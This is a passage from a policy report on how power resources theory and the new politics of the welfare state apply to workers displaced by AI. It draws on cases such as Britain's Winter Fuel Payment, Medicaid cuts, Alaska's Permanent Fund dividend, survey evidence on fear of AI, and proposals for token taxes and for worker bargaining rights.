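Pierson is much closer to Korpi here than their dispute over replacement rates suggests. He attributes the programmes' survival to their beneficiaries, but he attributes the wider shift in American incomes to a change in organised power, and quotes Korpi on how such a change affects which policies are feasible. He calls this a distinctively American story and leaves open how far it applies elsewhere.

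### Two cuts in the 2020s

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government announced that it would restrict the Winter Fuel Payment, a yearly £200 or £300 that had gone to almost all pensioner households. In England and Wales, only pensioners on means-tested benefits would keep it. About ten million people lost the payment that winter. The cut broke almost every rule of blame avoidance because it was immediate, easy to understand and clearly the chancellor's decision.

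The government had a huge majority and nearly five years before the next general election was due. Even so, in June 2025 it restored the payment to pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000, in time for the following winter, and arranged to recover it through the tax system from those with higher incomes. This fits new politics well. Unions had also opposed the cut and helped pass a motion against it at Labour's conference in September 2024, but the government held out until after it had done badly in the May 2025 local elections. The episode suggests that pensioners can still force a retreat, though the sums were small and some of the cut survived.

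The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became American law in July 2025, was a far larger test. It cut projected federal spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, by roughly $900 billion over ten years. Many adults under 65 would have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service to keep their cover, unless they were exempt. The act gave states until 1 January 2027 to introduce this requirement, with possible extensions to the end of 2028. It would also tighten limits on the taxes that many states use to finance Medicaid, starting in the 2028 budget year.

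Most of the losses were therefore due after the congressional elections of November 2026, and people who lost cover would often deal with a state office instead of the federal politicians who had passed the law. Congress also created a $50 billion fund for rural health care, which partly offset the losses for some of the hospitals most likely to object. Pierson's account of blame avoidance describes these methods well. But the size of the cut counts against the idea that health care is safe once enough people depend on it, since Medicaid covered around 70 million people.

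Weak unions alone cannot explain the change either, since only about a tenth of American employees belonged to a union in 2017 and in 2025. Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress in both years. In 2017 they tried to cut Medicaid as part of their attempt to repeal Barack Obama's health reform, but the Senate rejected the last version of the bill by two votes.

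## What both theories imply for people displaced by AI

By late 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment, but *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring in Canada, where youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

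Korpi and Pierson wrote about earlier kinds of job loss, so applying their theories to AI is an extrapolation. The inferences that follow are this report's own unless a named author draws them.

### The benefits displaced workers would need first

Most people who lost their jobs to AI would first claim unemployment insurance, and some would later depend on sickness benefits or means-tested aid. Unions are almost the only organised defenders of unemployment and sickness benefits, which fell more often than pensions after 1975. Automation could shrink those unions while the number of claimants rose, which would make cuts more tempting to governments and easier to pass.

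Fear of AI could also strengthen these benefits. If many more people expected to become unemployed, including those in well-paid office jobs, unemployment insurance might gain some of the middle-class support that has protected pensions.

Some people would lose protection through policy drift, without any cuts. Unemployment insurance usually requires a record of past work. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing staff, many of those who lose out will have no such record. Rules that push claimants to find work quickly also make less sense when there are fewer jobs. The new work requirement for Medicaid, for example, will apply even to many adults who can't find a job.

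A universal basic income would avoid these conditions because it is paid regularly to everyone, whether or not they work or need the money. An AI dividend would be a similar payment funded from the profits of AI. But either would be a new programme, and Pierson accepts that strong unions and left parties helped to make new programmes generous. His reasons for expecting a programme to last apply only once people rely on it. So although a basic income could give displaced workers political strength, they would already need some to win it.

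### How American pensioners gained political strength

Older Americans were once the least politically active age group. In *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, Campbell summarises her 2003 book's argument that the public pension changed this. Social Security began in 1935 with small payments to a fraction of retired people. By the 1970s it reached nearly all of them, and by the early 1980s older Americans were voting, donating and contacting officials more than younger people.

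Campbell argues that Social Security gave older people the money and free time to take part in politics and a reason to follow it. It also made them a recognisable group that parties and lobbyists could appeal to. When Reagan tried to cut benefits in 1981, older people flooded Congress with letters. Other changes over those decades may explain part of the rise in their political activity, but a second piece of evidence supports Campbell's account.

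Richer Americans usually take more part in politics than poorer ones. But *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell, 2002) used a 1990 survey to show that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to contact an elected official about their Social Security payments. Poorer pensioners also relied more on these payments. In 1992 the poorest two-fifths of older people got over 80 per cent of their income from Social Security, compared with 18 per cent for the richest fifth.

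People who lived on a basic income after losing their work would have as much at stake as pensioners, and plenty of free time, but they would be worse placed in other ways. Campbell notes that Social Security carries no stigma because recipients have paid into it. A payment to people without jobs may carry one. Pensioners also remain pensioners for life, whereas most unemployed people hope to find work again. An accountant and a call-centre worker who both lost their jobs to AI might not see themselves as members of the same group.

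### Alaska's dividend

A payment to everyone would reduce the stigma, and Alaska has made one since 1982. The Alaska Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil income and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend. A formula set the amount until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money during a severe budget shortfall. Walker said that without the cut, the dividend would disappear within a couple of years (Anchorage Daily News, *Gov. Walker's veto shaves Alaska Permanent Fund dividends to $1,022*, 2016).

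One current and two former legislators sued to defend the dividend, and Mike Dunleavy, then a state senator, sponsored two bills to pay residents the missing $1,030 or so each. But the state's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", as quoted by iNFOnews. Dunleavy later became governor and proposed full dividends, which legislators refused to pay.

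| Year | Payment per person |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $1,600 |
| 2019 | $1,606 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 |

The figures up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The 2026 payment was a $1,000 dividend plus $200 in energy relief. According to the Juneau Independent, the old formula would have produced a dividend of about $3,650, but paying it would have left a $1.5 billion deficit.

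Voters seem to have had some influence, as the payment rose in 2022, 2024 and 2026, all election years. Yet almost every Alaskan received it, and together they still could not protect the amount. Lack of public support probably does not explain this, since Route Fifty's *When You Give Alaskans a Universal Basic Income, They Still Keep Working* (2018) reported that support for the fund had deepened over a generation.

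A better explanation is that the dividend competed for money with schools and health care, which have strong defenders of their own. The Chilkat Valley News reports that the fund also pays for 50 to 60 per cent of state operations in an ordinary year, so a larger dividend would have left less for those services.

Each Alaskan also had much less at stake than a pensioner who lives on Social Security. Campbell (2012) lists a benefit's size and visibility among the features that shape its political effects, and the dividend is visible but small. People would have more reason to defend a payment large enough to live on, but it would be much harder to afford. The 2025 dividend cost $685 million. Paying the same number of people $12,000 a year would cost about $8.2 billion, nearly two-thirds of the $12.8 billion spending plan that, according to the Miami Herald, the Alaska House adopted in 2026.

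Alaska's dividend appears to increase voter turnout. Loeffler (2023), in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, compared the change in Alaska's turnout after 1982 with the change in other states. In the first election after the dividend began, the estimated effect was 8 percentage points in the simplest model and 18 in the full one. The estimate is fragile because it more than doubles when the controls change, and it would also include the effect of anything else that drew Alaskans to vote in 1982.

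James, Rivera and Smith (2022) used changes in the size of the payment instead, which is a stronger test. A payment 10 per cent larger raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The effects were concentrated among poor, young and minority voters. A basic income might therefore help displaced people become more politically active, though higher turnout did not prevent the cuts in Alaska.

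### What people who fear AI want

In *AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State*, Chueri (2026) used a 2024 OECD survey of more than 27,000 people in 27 countries to examine whether fear of AI is already changing what people want from government. About 35 per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that an AI tool would take over their job, or their job opportunities, within five years. This share was similar at every level of education, but ranged from around 20 per cent in Austria and Estonia to more than half in Turkey and South Korea.

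Chueri then estimated support for four policies, holding income, education, age, sex and job security constant. One was a robot tax, which would make it more expensive for firms to replace workers with machines.

| Policy | Support among people who fear replacement by AI | Support among people who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Robot taxes | about 60% | about 47% |
| Basic income | about 55% | about 50% |
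| Adult training | about 53% | over 60% |
| Unemployment benefits | nearly half | nearly half, slightly lower |

Widespread fear of AI should make it easier to build the kind of coalition that Esping-Andersen thought labour needed. But people who feared AI were only slightly more supportive than others of unemployment benefits, the programme they would probably need first. They also had reason to disagree among themselves, because respondents who thought many claimants were undeserving preferred robot taxes and training, while poorer respondents were more likely to favour unemployment benefits and basic income. Chueri expects growing conflict over whether work should remain people's main source of income.

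In countries with high social spending, people who feared AI were less likely to want more generous unemployment benefits or a basic income. This is compatible with new politics, because people can defend a programme without wanting to expand it. But the survey measured fear of losing work, and people who have lost it may think differently. Chueri also had no earlier answers to the same questions, so the study cannot show that AI changed anyone's mind.

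Uncertainty about who will lose may make it even harder to organise. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, finds that forecasts of which occupations and industries are most vulnerable differ widely. This disagreement may help explain why many people fear for their own jobs while a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall effects.

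According to the preprint, capital is also becoming more concentrated because AI needs so much computing power, and technology companies have a stronger incentive to influence their regulators. In Korpi's terms, capital would be gaining power resources while labour was losing them. This could make a new programme harder to win even if most voters supported it.

### If labour itself loses its value

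Union density fell after the 1970s, but employers still needed workers. A strike could still stop production, and unions could in principle recruit again. If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, labour power would lose much of its value as a political resource, and organising could not restore that value.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI would weaken people's leverage over governments as well as employers. Strikes would lose their force because employers could turn to AI. States have historically relied on people to pay taxes, fight wars and run the administration, and the paper argues that this gave them reasons to provide education and extend political rights. AI would reduce this reliance. It could also do much of the work of soldiers and police, who can currently refuse orders, and help governments prevent protests.

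On this view, generous benefits would not solve the problem, because a state that paid them out of AI profits would gain leverage over the people who lived on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's economic security would then depend on how well their political system worked.

Pensioners cannot strike, yet they have repeatedly made governments retreat from benefit cuts, most recently over Britain's Winter Fuel Payment. Pierson's mechanism depends largely on votes, so it could still work for people whose labour nobody needed, provided that elections were competitive and there was enough tax revenue to pay the benefits. But today's pensioners live in countries where other people's work still provides much of that revenue and keeps the state running, so their success does not show that elections would remain competitive if almost nobody's work were needed.

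Displaced workers may have more influence early in the process than later. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that voters shut out of an AI boom would be furious and might prevent it. This would give governments and AI companies a reason to offer compensation while they still needed public consent.

### Paying for benefits without taxing wages

Labour taxes raise more money than any other kind of tax in many rich countries, and this revenue would shrink with wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from labour taxes, as a share of GDP:

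(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to capital, and ε is an elasticity that governs the taxable labour base. If ε is 0.5 and labour receives 60 per cent of national income, labour taxes can raise at most about 46 per cent of GDP. That maximum falls to 18 per cent if labour's share is 20 per cent, and to just under 5 per cent if its share is 5 per cent. These are upper limits, not forecasts, but a government that relied on labour taxes could not finance a large welfare state if labour's share were 5 per cent.

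Irwin and colleagues propose studying a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and that AI companies often charge for. A 10 per cent tax would add 10 cents to each dollar spent on tokens. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive revenue. Businesses would be exempt when they used AI to produce something else, which would reduce the damage to investment.

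It is far from clear how large a replacement governments will need. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) analysed scenarios for the American economy with different amounts of productivity growth, inequality, job displacement and capital income. They stress that the effects of AI are highly uncertain and favour policies that would work reasonably well in several of these scenarios.

A token tax could pay for benefits, but politicians would still have to decide to provide them. Irwin and colleagues fear that governments funded by AI would lose their incentive to look after citizens. They compare such governments to rentier states, which get most of their income from natural resources. They give Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claim that most citizens of rentier states live in "abject poverty".

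This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizenship has done more to secure benefits than the value of people's labour. Both are high-income countries that give citizens free public health care and schooling, and both have long employed many citizens in secure government jobs. Saudi Arabia also makes monthly cash payments to millions of people through its Citizen's Account programme, and in 2024 Oman introduced benefits for older people and children regardless of income. Foreign workers, who hold most private-sector jobs in both countries, have much weaker claims to support.

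Kulveit and colleagues argue more cautiously that resource income lets governments act more independently of their citizens, partly by buying loyalty. Saudi Arabia fits this claim better. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the region, its government announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, it tripled value-added tax to 15 per cent and suspended a cost-of-living allowance for public employees. Saudis could not vote the government out, but the danger of unrest still gave it a reason to be generous. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to weaken that reason.

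Alaska is a more hopeful case because its elections remain competitive even though the Permanent Fund and oil provide most of the state's revenue. But it belongs to a much larger democracy whose economy still depends on human work. Neither Alaska nor the Gulf states can show what would happen if a whole country stopped needing its citizens' labour.

### Rebuilding worker power while workers are still needed

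If labour's leverage may disappear, workers have a strong reason to use it now. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, calls for laws requiring employers to tell staff how they use AI and to consult or even negotiate with them before introducing it. It also calls for new bargaining rights for unions and seats for workers on company boards. These measures could influence whether firms use AI to assist their staff or to replace them.

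IPPR also proposes portable benefits that people would keep when they changed jobs. A levy would finance a shared fund, and each worker would have a digital wallet with money to spend on union membership, training or legal help from approved organisations. This would help people in insecure work, who have little influence over any single employer. It also fits power resources theory closely, because the benefit would directly fund the organisations that could defend it.

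These proposals would be most useful if AI displaced people gradually and most workers remained employed. Irwin and colleagues cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new technology brings broad prosperity only if it makes additional workers more productive and workers can bargain for a share of the gains. IPPR's plan addresses workers' bargaining power. If AI made additional workers almost worthless to employers, a seat on the board might delay redundancies, but a union could put little pressure on them by withholding labour. A levy that depended on employment would also raise less as jobs disappeared.

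Workers could use their remaining strength to win rights that do not depend on having a job, such as a basic income or a public share in AI profits. The legal form of such a right would matter. Alaska's dividend formula is still in state law, but legislators can ignore it because the state's constitution does not guarantee the payment.
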